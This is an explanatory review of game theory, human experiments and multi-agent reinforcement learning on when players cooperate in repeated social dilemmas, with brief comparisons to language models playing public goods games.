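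The backward induction argument also requires a game with only one equilibrium in a single round. If there are several, players can agree to reward earlier cooperation by playing a better equilibrium at the end. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work in which this supports cooperation over a fixed number of rounds. The threshold game of Willis and colleagues has several equilibria. With four players, nobody cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is exactly two cooperating, which leaves all four better off. A known last round should therefore undermine cooperation less in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

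The traveler's dilemma is the clearest example of reasoning leaving players worse off, even when they play only once. The economist Kaushik Basu devised it in 1994 and describes it in *The Traveler's Dilemma* in Scientific American. An airline has damaged two identical antiques, and each owner separately claims a value between 2 and 100 dollars. If the claims match, both owners receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 2 dollars for the owner who made it and minus 2 dollars for the other. Tewolde and colleagues used a smaller version with claims from 2 to 5 dollars. The table gives a player's own payoff.

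| Own claim | Partner claims 2 | Partner claims 3 | Partner claims 4 | Partner claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Claiming 5 is never better than claiming 4 and is sometimes worse, so a careful player rules it out. If the partner has also ruled out 5, the same reasoning rules out 4, and one more step rules out 3, leaving only 2. Two players who take none of these steps earn $5 each, and every step they both take lowers each player's earnings by $1. In the full game, their earnings fall from $100 each to $2.

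Unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest claim is not always the best reply. Against a partner who claims 100, a player who claims 2 gets 4 dollars, while a player who claims 99 gets 101. A player gains by reasoning to the end only if the partner does so too, and the partner has to expect the same of the player. Few people reason that far. Basu describes an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society played the full game against one another. Of the 45 who settled on a single number, 3 chose 2, 10 chose 100 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99.

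Longer thought doesn't seem to lead people to the lowest claim either. In an online version with claims from 180 to 300, 55 percent of about 2,500 respondents chose 300, and fewer than one in seven chose 180. Those who chose 295 to 299 took the longest, averaging 96 seconds. They had probably reasoned through a few steps and stopped. The size of the bonus also affects what people claim, although it doesn't change the formal argument. When students played repeatedly for small sums, their claims fell towards the equilibrium when the bonus was large and rose towards the maximum when it was small.

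Basu writes that he would claim about 95 and expect a like-minded opponent to ignore the formal argument too. He calls this "meta-rationality" and admits it is hard to formalise. The difficulty is that a player who is sure the opponent will claim 95 does better by claiming 94.

### A small doubt about the other player

Backward induction requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, each knows that the other is rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Kreps and colleagues found that the argument fails if there is even slight doubt about a player's rationality.

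In their main model, player B thinks there is a small chance, ε, that player A can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise A is selfish and rational. A selfish A has a reputation to protect, because if it defects after B has cooperated, B knows that A is selfish and, by backward induction, both defect in every remaining round. If A copies tit-for-tat instead, B can't tell which type A is. B can test A by cooperating until A defects and then defecting for good. Compared with mutual defection, B loses at most one point this way, and gains many points over a long game if A really does play tit-for-tat.

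The proof shows that, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a selfish A is certain to copy tit-for-tat as long as more than 8/ε + 2 rounds remain. This threshold is 82 rounds if ε is 10 percent and 802 if ε is 1 percent, however long the game is. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 10 percent, A therefore copies tit-for-tat for at least the first 918.

This conclusion is stronger than the folk theorem's because it covers every equilibrium of the game that Kreps and colleagues consider, and permanent defection is no longer one of them. But the formula gives no guarantee for short games, and a ten-round game like Affonso's is too short for any value of ε. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well appear in shorter games, but their proof doesn't establish it.

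The doubt can also be very indirect. Cooperation is possible even if B knows for certain that A is selfish, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A then copies tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it profits too. Kreps and colleagues show that further layers of doubt can be added in the same way. Doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the length is enough to make cooperation possible. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and report that it appears to predict behaviour well.

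Language models often have good reason to be unsure how another model will play. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, players couldn't tell which model they faced, so a selfish model that planned ahead would have had reason to imitate GPT-4o's conditional cooperation.

The outcome depends, though, on what kind of irrational player the others have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a suitable choice of this type can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows, however small the type's probability. Kreps and colleagues get cooperation because B suspects that A may be playing tit-for-tat. If B instead suspected that A might be a bully, the outcome could be much less equal.

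Theorists also disagree on whether common knowledge of rationality is enough for backward induction. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that it is, for games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. Robert Stalnaker proved that it is not. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the conflict to what players would conclude from moves that never happen. Suppose a player expects its partner to defect at once, and the partner cooperates. If the player still assumes that the partner will be rational from then on, backward induction holds. If it takes the surprise as evidence that it misjudged the partner, the induction can fail, and a clever partner might cooperate for that reason. Halpern gives a model in which both proofs are correct under their own assumptions. In a signed note in Scientific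 American, Basu expects game theorists to give up the assumption of common knowledge altogether.

### Players with limited memory

Cooperation can also survive a known last round if the players are too simple to plan for it. Theorists model such players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of memory states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next for each move the partner might make. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

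Suppose two such machines play a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds, and both use grim trigger. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate until the last round and defect there. Because its partner cooperates in every earlier round, a machine can identify the last round only by counting, which takes T states, one for each round. A machine with fewer states must defect earlier or not at all. Defecting in the second-to-last round gains a point but loses one in the last round, and defecting any earlier produces a net loss. So if each machine has between 2 and T − 1 states, neither player can gain by leaving grim trigger.

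*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), by Abraham Neyman, goes well beyond this simple case. Neyman restates the result in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range would run from 10 states to a billion, although 1,000 rounds may not be long enough for the theorem to apply. A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, but in the equilibrium the players follow an intricate pattern of moves that takes up their memory and leaves too little for counting.

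If the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, however, the limit stops mattering, and the only equilibrium outcome is again defection throughout. A machine with a single state can't react to anything, so it also does best by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore possible only when capacity falls between these extremes.

Neyman's players are perfectly selfish and choose the best machine available to them, but they are limited in what they can carry out. A language model whose instructions state both the current round and the total doesn't need to count rounds, so Neyman's result gives little reason to expect cooperation in a game like Affonso's. A later section covers what models do in the last round.

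A limit on memory can support cooperation, but a preference for using less memory can undermine it. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies infinitely repeated games between machines whose owners want the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. When two grim-trigger machines meet, both always cooperate and neither uses its punishment state, so each owner can remove that state without losing any payoff. The partner can then defect without being punished, so the pair is no longer in equilibrium. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason.

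In Rubinstein's model, a threat survives only if the machine also uses its punishment states in ordinary play. This leaves permanent defection and patterns in which the players take turns exploiting each other. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, strict turn-taking gives each player 1.5 points a round, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Rubinstein compares the discarded threats to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

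The conclusion depends on what is penalised. Rubinstein penalises keeping a rule of behaviour ready, but not working out which rule is best. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* reports a simulation in which automata evolved towards cooperation. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised larger automata, but not when it penalised switching between states.

### When players misread each other

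The calculations so far assume that players correctly observe each other's moves. Suppose instead that each move has a 1 percent chance of looking like a defection to everyone, including the player who made it. Two players using grim trigger then have about a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in each round of cooperation, and after the first one both defect forever.

False alarms hardly change the players' reason to cooperate. If η is the chance of a false alarm per round, the condition becomes δ(1 − η) ≥ 1/2, so the threshold rises only from 0.50 to about 0.51. But false alarms do shorten cooperation. If the game goes on long enough, the first one comes after about 50 rounds on average with two players and about 15 with seven. Perfectly rational players can therefore lose most of their possible gain in a long game even if no one chooses to defect first. Shorter punishments limit this loss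 but, as shown above, need a higher δ.

Fudenberg and Maskin note that when players can't observe moves directly and have to infer them from results that depend partly on chance, even very patient players may fall short of outcomes that infinitely patient ones could reach.

However, players don't need to know who defected if they use a group-wide trigger, where everyone stops contributing once the total falls short. This could in principle have worked even with the reshuffled numbers in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but one free-rider or one misread contribution would end cooperation for the whole group.

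### How much trust the first move needs

Even with an uncertain ending and perfect observation, a player has to guess which equilibrium the others are playing. Suppose each partner either uses grim trigger or always defects. Cooperating in the first round then costs a fixed amount, and it brings a gain in later rounds only if every partner uses grim trigger. A selfish player should cooperate if

(chance that all partners use grim trigger) × (gain per later round) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (cost in the first round)

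In the prisoner's dilemma, the cost and the gain are both 1 point. With endowments of 1, the cost is 0.5 and the gain is 1 in Li and Shirado's public goods game, and they are about 0.77 and 0.6 in the seven-player game without sanctions. The table uses δ = 0.8, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments, and treats the partners as independent.

| Game | Lowest δ with full trust | Chance needed that all partners use grim trigger | Chance needed for each partner |
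|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| Public goods, 4 players, α = 2 | 0.33 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Public goods, 7 players, α = 1.6 | 0.56 | 32% | 83% |

The four-player game has the lowest threshold for δ, but cooperation in it requires twice as much trust in each partner as in the prisoner's dilemma, because a single defector among the other three ends cooperation. With seven players, a selfish player that thinks each of the others has a 75 percent chance of using grim trigger should still defect, even though the game is likely to continue. This kind of caution could explain some of the defection by reasoning models in groups, and better arithmetic wouldn't remove it.

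Friendlier preferences wouldn't guarantee cooperation. In one version of their model, Kreps and colleagues let each player suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake. Long cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is an outcome without it. Even two players who each know that the other enjoys mutual cooperation will cooperate only if each expects the other to do so.

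## What experiments with people show

Psychologists and economists have studied thinking and cooperation in two ways. Some make people decide quickly or slowly, usually in a game played once, and their results seemed to show that deliberation makes people more selfish. Others compare people who score high and low on a reasoning test, usually over many rounds. In these experiments, more intelligent groups seemed to cooperate more. The claim about deliberation has held up much less well than the claim about intelligence.

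### Deciding quickly and deciding slowly

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak proposed that people form a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life. In their account, people who have to answer at once follow the habit, while those with time to think notice that an anonymous game with strangers is different and keep the money. Li and Shirado later borrowed the title for their paper on language models.

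They first tested this by recording how long people took to decide, and found that faster deciders contributed more. This is weak evidence, because people who decide quickly may differ from slow deciders in other ways. They therefore also randomly assigned people either to decide within 10 seconds or to wait at least that long. The game was a four-player public goods game with the same returns as the one Li and Shirado gave to language models. In their seventh study, people under time pressure contributed 15.3 percentage points more than people who had to wait, excluding everyone who broke the time rule. With those people included, the difference was 8.6 points.

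Other researchers got mixed results. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) varied whether players knew what the others had contributed and whether the others were people or computers, and found no reliable effect of time pressure. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that time pressure raised contributions when the instructions presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative wording. Cone and Rand also cite evidence that the effect weakens in people who have played such games before, as one would expect if a habit from daily life produces it.

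### The people who missed the time limit

In 2017, 21 laboratories each reported a preregistered replication of the seventh study's main conditions. Among everyone assigned to a condition, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. When only participants who had followed the time rule were counted, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more.

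The two figures differ so much because 65.9 percent of the people under time pressure missed the limit, while only 7.5 percent of the others failed to wait. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but dropping two thirds of one group and hardly anyone from the other undoes this. Suppose a third of people are quick and contribute 60 percent of their money, the rest are slow and contribute 45 percent, and time pressure changes nothing. Both full groups then contribute 50 percent on average. But if only the quick people meet the limit, the analysis compares their 60 percent with roughly 50 percent among those who waited, a gap of about 10 points that time pressure did not cause.

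Including people who took longer than 10 seconds can't explain the whole result, although a defender of the original finding could argue that they did not really decide by intuition and so diluted a real effect. If time pressure raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34.1 percent who met the limit and had no effect on anyone else, the full groups should still have differed by about 3.5 points. The laboratories found no sign of this difference, though one that small is harder to tell apart from chance.

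Another objection, raised in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, is that the original time limit was too generous because people could study the instructions for as long as they liked before the 10 seconds began. In that paper's experiment, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the clock started on the instructions page, and extreme time pressure lowered cooperation. This design keeps people from planning in advance, but it may also leave them unsure what their options mean.

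The effect may also exist only in some people. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* reports a small effect in samples representative of the population. Among prosocial people, who already cared about others' payoffs, slower decisions went with lower contributions, while among selfish people decision time was unrelated to contributions. The paper suggests this is because prosocial people are mostly conditional cooperators, who may lose confidence in the other players as they think about the game. If so, deliberation would lower cooperation through distrust as well as greed, but the data are correlational and can't establish the cause.

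Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have reached different conclusions about whether time pressure increases cooperation in one-shot games. If it does, the average effect is probably small.

### Test scores and cooperation over many rounds

The evidence on intelligence comes mostly from repeated games. In an early study, Garrett Jones (2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from different American universities. Cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher for every 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, describe this result and its main weakness, that students at those universities also differed in many other ways. University averages also can't show whether the higher-scoring students at each university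 were the ones who cooperated.

Proto and colleagues sorted students from one university, Warwick, by their scores on a Raven test, in which they chose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days after the test, high scorers played with other high scorers and low scorers with other low scorers, without being told why they were grouped together. Each student played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. If both players cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

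With a continuation probability of 0.75, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring groups. The 2019 journal version also reports a large, positive long-run effect of intelligence on cooperation.

The next table gives the cooperation rate over the whole session and the estimated shares of two kinds of strategy in the last five games. Conditional strategies here include grim trigger, tit-for-tat and some similar strategies. The small remaining share in the first two rows is unconditional cooperation.

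| Continuation probability | Test scores | Cooperation rate | Used conditional strategies | Always defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | High | 69% | 87% | 4% |
| 0.75 | Low | 43% | 53% | 44% |
| 0.5 | High | 39% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Low | 28% | 23% | 77% |

Whether high scorers cooperated depended on the incentives. With a continuation probability of 0.5, most of them defected by the end. Much of the difference in cooperation between them and the low scorers came from a single session in which cooperation rose. Without that session, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates.

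Defection was often a reasonable choice in the shorter games. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at both continuation probabilities, because the threshold with these payoffs is only 0.08, but a player also needs some trust in the partner. By the calculation in the previous section, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner has at least a 16 percent chance of using grim trigger when the continuation probability is 0.75, and at least a 38 percent chance when it is 0.5. In the high-scoring groups at 0.5, about 40 percent of players used conditional strategies, close to the break-even point, so conditional cooperation and constant defection earned nearly the same, 30.2 and 30.0 points a round.

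In the low-scoring groups at 0.75, by contrast, conditional cooperation would have earned 36.4 points a round and constant defection only 29.0, yet 44 percent of players always defected, giving up a fifth of what they could have earned. This may be partly because players saw only their own partners' moves, so someone who had met several defectors could easily have underestimated how many others were willing to cooperate.

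High scorers also decided faster, so they got more practice by playing more rounds in the 45 minutes available. Proto and colleagues therefore compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds. At a continuation probability of 0.75, 74 percent of high scorers and 50 percent of low scorers were using conditional strategies by then, so practice explains only part of the gap. However, researchers cannot assign intelligence at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that were not measured.

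### Slips in following a strategy

Low scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues classify this move as an error, and the payoffs support this classification. The defector gains 2 points at once but, if the partner stops cooperating, loses 23 in every later round, an expected loss of 69 points because the game lasts three more rounds on average. Such defections made up about 2.5 percent of choices after mutual cooperation, but each could end cooperation for the rest of the game, and players who had met defectors were less likely to cooperate with their next partners.

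The researchers compare these slips to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. They tested the idea with a stag hunt, a game in which a player who abandons a successful agreement loses points immediately. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. In another game, where breaking an agreement brought a small immediate gain, low scorers again broke it more often. The scores therefore seem to matter mainly when a player has to turn down an immediate gain to protect a larger one later.

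Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, then tested what happens when high and low scorers play together. They had 214 people in Heidelberg play the same prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.75, some in groups sorted by score and others in mixed groups. Over roughly the first 20 games, high scorers in sorted groups earned about 2.5 points more than players in mixed groups, while low scorers in sorted groups earned about 5.6 points less. Since the two sorted groups were equally large, sorting lowered average earnings by about 1.5 points. Mixing therefore raised collective welfare, though high scorers did somewhat worse.

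In Heidelberg, low scorers learned to cooperate faster when some of their partners were high scorers, the opposite of what happened when Li and Shirado mixed o1 with GPT-4o.

However, high scorers in mixed groups were less likely than those in sorted groups to cooperate after a partner defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players carry out strategies as automata, the simple machines described in the previous section. A player can make an error in transition, such as starting to punish a partner who has cooperated, or an error in action, which means choosing the wrong move despite being in the right state. Always defecting requires only one state, so a player who does it can't make an error in transition.

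In the model, strategies that earn more become more common. As errors become more frequent, the population shifts towards harsher strategies, such as grim trigger and especially constant defection. Most players in the experiment had estimated error rates between 0 and 30 percent, and players used harsher strategies in groups where errors were more common.

People respond differently to some kinds of error. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more forgiving when the experimenter sometimes changed a player's move at random. The researchers suggest that punishment makes less sense when it can't make the partner more careful.

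The players in Heidelberg did not know one another's intelligence scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. The benefit of mixing may therefore depend partly on players not knowing how intelligent their partners are.

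### How both findings could hold

Even if deliberation lowers cooperation in one-shot games, intelligence could still raise it in repeated ones. In a one-shot game, the only thing to discover is the gain from free-riding. In a long repeated game, a player also has to notice that the partner will respond, choose a strategy that takes this into account and stick to it. Players who manage this may cooperate if enough partners do the same, but those who notice only the gain from free-riding will defect.

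The personality results from Warwick point the same way. Proto and colleagues also sorted students by conscientiousness and found that the more conscientious groups cooperated less. The facet responsible was cautiousness, which the questionnaire measured with reverse-scored statements such as "Jump into things without thinking". Students who said they think before acting therefore cooperated less in much the same repeated game where high test scorers cooperated more. The comparison covers only 122 students, and cautious people may avoid cooperation because it is risky rather than because they have thought about it longer.

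Response times also show that a fast choice need not be intuitive. In the high-scoring groups, players took less time to cooperate than to defect, though they had been no more cooperative than low scorers at the beginning. Cooperation became the quick choice once it was established, and defecting took extra thought. A researcher who looked only at response times late in the session might have concluded that these players cooperated by instinct.

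More intelligent people are not always more selfish in one-shot games either. In a trust game that Proto and colleagues cite, players with higher intelligence scores sent more money to a stranger, who could return some of it or keep it all. When they moved second, their choices depended more on what the first player had done. They returned more if that player had been generous and less if not.

### From students to language models

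These experiments are a poor guide to how reasoning affects a language model. In people, deliberation has little or no effect when the analysis includes every participant, whereas GPT-4o's contributions fell sharply when Li and Shirado made it write out reasoning steps. That fall is very unlikely to come from the same tendency. A time limit may also stop people from reading the instructions properly, while a language model receives the whole prompt however short its answer is.

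Higher intelligence was associated with more cooperation only after practice. At Warwick, students with high and low intelligence scores cooperated about equally for roughly their first 20 rounds and diverged only after playing with several partners. Li and Shirado's groups played only ten rounds, all with the same partners. A model that starts each game without a record of earlier games cannot learn from one partner how to treat the next. Evidence that intelligent students learn to cooperate therefore gives little reason to expect a capable model to cooperate in its first game.

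Reasoning models may not make the same errors as people. Proto and colleagues attribute errors in transition, in which a player misapplies a strategy, mainly to working memory, but a model can usually read the earlier moves in its prompt. It may still misapply a strategy, and an experimenter could measure how often by counting its defections after mutual cooperation. The experiments with people also use test scores to compare students who differ in ability, while training a model to reason may also change what it tries to achieve.

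## What agents do when each learns on its own

Computer scientists can study agents that start without the habits people bring to an experiment from daily life and learn only from the payoffs they receive. The simplest are independent learners, each of which improves its own reward and treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment. In a prisoner's dilemma, two of them often end up defecting against each other, but they can learn to cooperate with certain payoffs or if they remember the last round. Greater ability can make them more or less cooperative, depending on the game.

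### How defection takes over

Many of these experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of what each move is worth and usually makes the move with the higher estimate. Now and then it explores by making a random move. After each round, it updates the estimate for the move it made. If the agent remembers nothing about earlier rounds, the update is

new estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × payoff

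Suppose two such agents have a learning rate of 0.2 and play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They have been cooperating for a while, and each values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1. One of them then explores and defects. It earns 3, so its estimate for defecting becomes

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Three more experiments raise the agent's estimate for defecting to 1.72, 1.98 and 2.18. Defecting now looks better than cooperating, so the agent starts to defect by choice. Its partner earns 0 in each of these rounds, and after four of them the partner's estimate for cooperating has fallen from 2 to 0.82. The partner expects 1 from defecting, so it defects too.

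The first agent now earns 1 from defecting instead of 3. It lowers its estimate of what defecting earns, but the update doesn't connect the lower payoff with its own earlier defections. It tries cooperating again a few times, earns 0 because the partner is defecting, and goes back to defecting. Both agents now earn 1 point a round, half of what they earned before.

More accurate estimates wouldn't prevent this, because defecting does earn more against a partner whose behaviour is fixed. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) give the general argument in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*. Once learning has settled, each agent's partner no longer changes, and Q-learning finds the best reply to such a partner. The result should therefore be a Nash equilibrium, and for agents without memory the only one is mutual defection. Waltman and Kaymak cite experiments in which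 memoryless agents always ended up defecting, though they also found exceptions.

### What a memory of earlier rounds adds

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) had Q-learners play against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. The learners could take earlier moves into account, and all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat.

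An agent with memory keeps separate estimates for each situation, such as "both cooperated last time". It updates them using the payoff plus δ times the value of the best move in the next situation, rather than the payoff alone. Here δ is the agent's patience, the weight it gives to the next round.

With δ = 0.75, cooperating with tit-for-tat in every round is worth 8 points. An agent that defects earns 3 points at once, but tit-for-tat defects in the next round. The agent's best response is then to cooperate, earning 0 in that round and restoring mutual cooperation afterward, which is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 points. Defecting is therefore worth 3 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.5 points, less than the 8 from cooperating. The agent's estimate of the value of defecting includes its partner's reaction because that reaction comes in the next round and is always the same.

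Sandholm and Crites found that learning was much harder against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing. Agents did best when they could see a longer history, stored their estimates in a table rather than a neural network, and explored for longer. Memory lets an agent learn how its partner answers a particular move, but not that its own behaviour is gradually changing the partner's strategy. A later section covers methods that account for this influence.

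### Larger networks in two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy to carry out. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games in which agents had to learn how to cooperate and how to defect, as well as which to choose. The agents moved around a grid, saw part of it as an image, and used a neural network to estimate the value of actions such as stepping, turning and firing a beam.

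In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which reappear after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. The hits earn no points, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the other agent is gone. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection.

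To see which dilemmas these games contained, the researchers took agents that had learned to cooperate and agents that had learned to defect, paired them in every combination, and recorded what each earned. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had the payoff structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In Wolfpack, they found prisoner's dilemmas and two other kinds.

They then trained agents with smaller and larger neural networks.

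| Game | Effect of a larger network | Behaviour that is harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | More firing, so more defection | Defecting, because the agent has to aim at a moving rival |
| Wolfpack | Fewer lone captures, so more cooperation | Cooperating, because the wolves have to coordinate |

DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), adds that larger networks defected more in Gathering no matter how scarce the apples were. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by saying that extra capacity helps with whichever behaviour is more complicated. In Gathering, an agent has to track its rival to hit it, but can almost ignore it while collecting apples. Wolves that cooperate must either find each other first or have one wait near the prey, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner.

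The results count against any general rule that more capable agents cooperate more, or that they cooperate less. However, they come from only two network sizes and measure firing and lone hunting rather than the agents' combined earnings. The explanation also can't account for defection by reasoning models in Li and Shirado's games, where a model chooses between Option A and Option B and both take equal skill to carry out.

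More patient agents defected more in both of these games, whereas in the folk theorem, players who care more about the future can sustain cooperation more easily. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because removing a rival takes time now but brings more apples later. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to defect, since one agent couldn't collect them all.

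By contrast, training each agent on a larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games. According to Leibo and colleagues, the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than aim it. In Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

### How better harvesting lowered everyone's earnings

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents collect apples that grow back only if other apples are nearby. At each step, a missing apple has a 10 percent chance of returning if more than four others are close by, and a 1 percent chance if there are one or two. Agents that strip an area therefore get nothing more from it until the episode ends, after about 1,000 steps.

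A single agent learned to harvest apples without destroying its supply, but in a group, learning at first made the agents worse off. They began by moving at random, which left plenty of apples to grow back, and their total earnings were close to the highest they ever reached. As they got better at finding apples, they stripped the map. At the low point, roughly 1,500 episodes into training, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

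Earnings then recovered because the agents began removing one another from the game, not because they held back. Each had a beam that could remove another agent for 25 steps. When apples became scarce, the agents learned that using the beam left more for themselves, and they later used it even when apples were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. After thousands of episodes, the group's total earnings were only slightly higher than at the start, when the agents had moved at random. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner.

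Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent kept the others out of part of the map, harvested that part sustainably and earned more than they did. The others generally depleted the rest of the map. When all agents had the beam, earnings were more unequal on maps with walled areas that an agent could easily defend.

The researchers conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to preserve a shared resource, without negotiation. But their agents found a wasteful solution. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, no matter what the others did, so in equilibrium everyone used it. Total earnings would have been highest if seven agents had refrained.

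### When learners settle on cooperation

Waltman and Kaymak showed that even agents without memory don't always end in mutual defection. Their proof uses a learning rate of 1, which makes each estimate equal to the last payoff from that move. The agents explore very rarely, and the worse a move looks, the less often they try it. With R, P and S as the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone, the agents settle on mutual cooperation if

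R − P > 2(P − S)

and on mutual defection if the left side is smaller.

The factor of 2 arises because one accidental defection is enough to end mutual cooperation, while ending mutual defection takes an accidental cooperation by both agents in the same round. The accidental defection appears to lower an agent's payoff by R − P, and each accidental cooperation by P − S. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, R − P is 1 and 2(P − S) is 2, so the agents end in defection. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the values are 3 and 2, and the agents end in cooperation. They cooperate without understanding the partner's incentives, because the accidents that would end cooperation are rarer than those that would end defection. This advantage would disappear if they explored equally often whatever the apparent loss.

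*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) covers a wide class of Q-learning methods for agents without memory. Learning always converges to one of two states, and the relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether the agents cooperate or defect.

Agents that remember one round can learn strategies that respond to what their partner did. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied agents that never stop exploring and so never settle permanently. They therefore measured the share of time the agents spent on each pair of strategies.

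With this memory, it is an equilibrium for both agents to always defect. For some payoffs, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are also equilibria. A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. After the same accident, two players using grim trigger would keep defecting until chance restored cooperation, and such pairs almost never appeared in the simulations.

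Meylahn and Schäfer assumed that an equilibrium lasts longer if agents lose more by departing from it, because it then takes a longer run of misleading payoffs to reverse their estimates. The comparison is easiest without exploration. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once costs P − S. Against a partner using win-stay, lose-shift, defecting once gains T − R immediately, where T is the temptation payoff, and loses R − P in the next round. Setting the two net losses equal gives the patience at which cooperation and defection are equally stable:

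δ = (T + P − R − S) / (R − P)

If an agent makes a random move in a share x of rounds, the boundary becomes

δ = 2(T + P − R − S) / [(1 − x) × (2(R − P) − x(R + T − P − S))]

Above this value, learners should use cooperative strategies most of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the boundary is 2 even without exploration, so no amount of patience is enough, because δ cannot exceed 1. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the boundary is 0.67 without exploration and 0.85 if 10 percent of moves are random. At 20 percent it rises above 1, and cooperation should never dominate. Without exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for these payoffs from δ = 0.33, so learners need considerably more patience to cooperate most of the time than to make cooperation an equilibrium.

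The researchers tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, patience, learning rate and exploration rate, running each combination ten times for 200 million rounds. They scored the boundary's predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome earns at most 0.5. The scores were 0.91 to 0.92 for predicting whether cooperative or defecting strategies would dominate. The boundary was much better at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of the rounds (about 0.95) than whether mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7). Near the boundary, one agent exploited the other in many rounds, and each agent was the exploiter about equally often.

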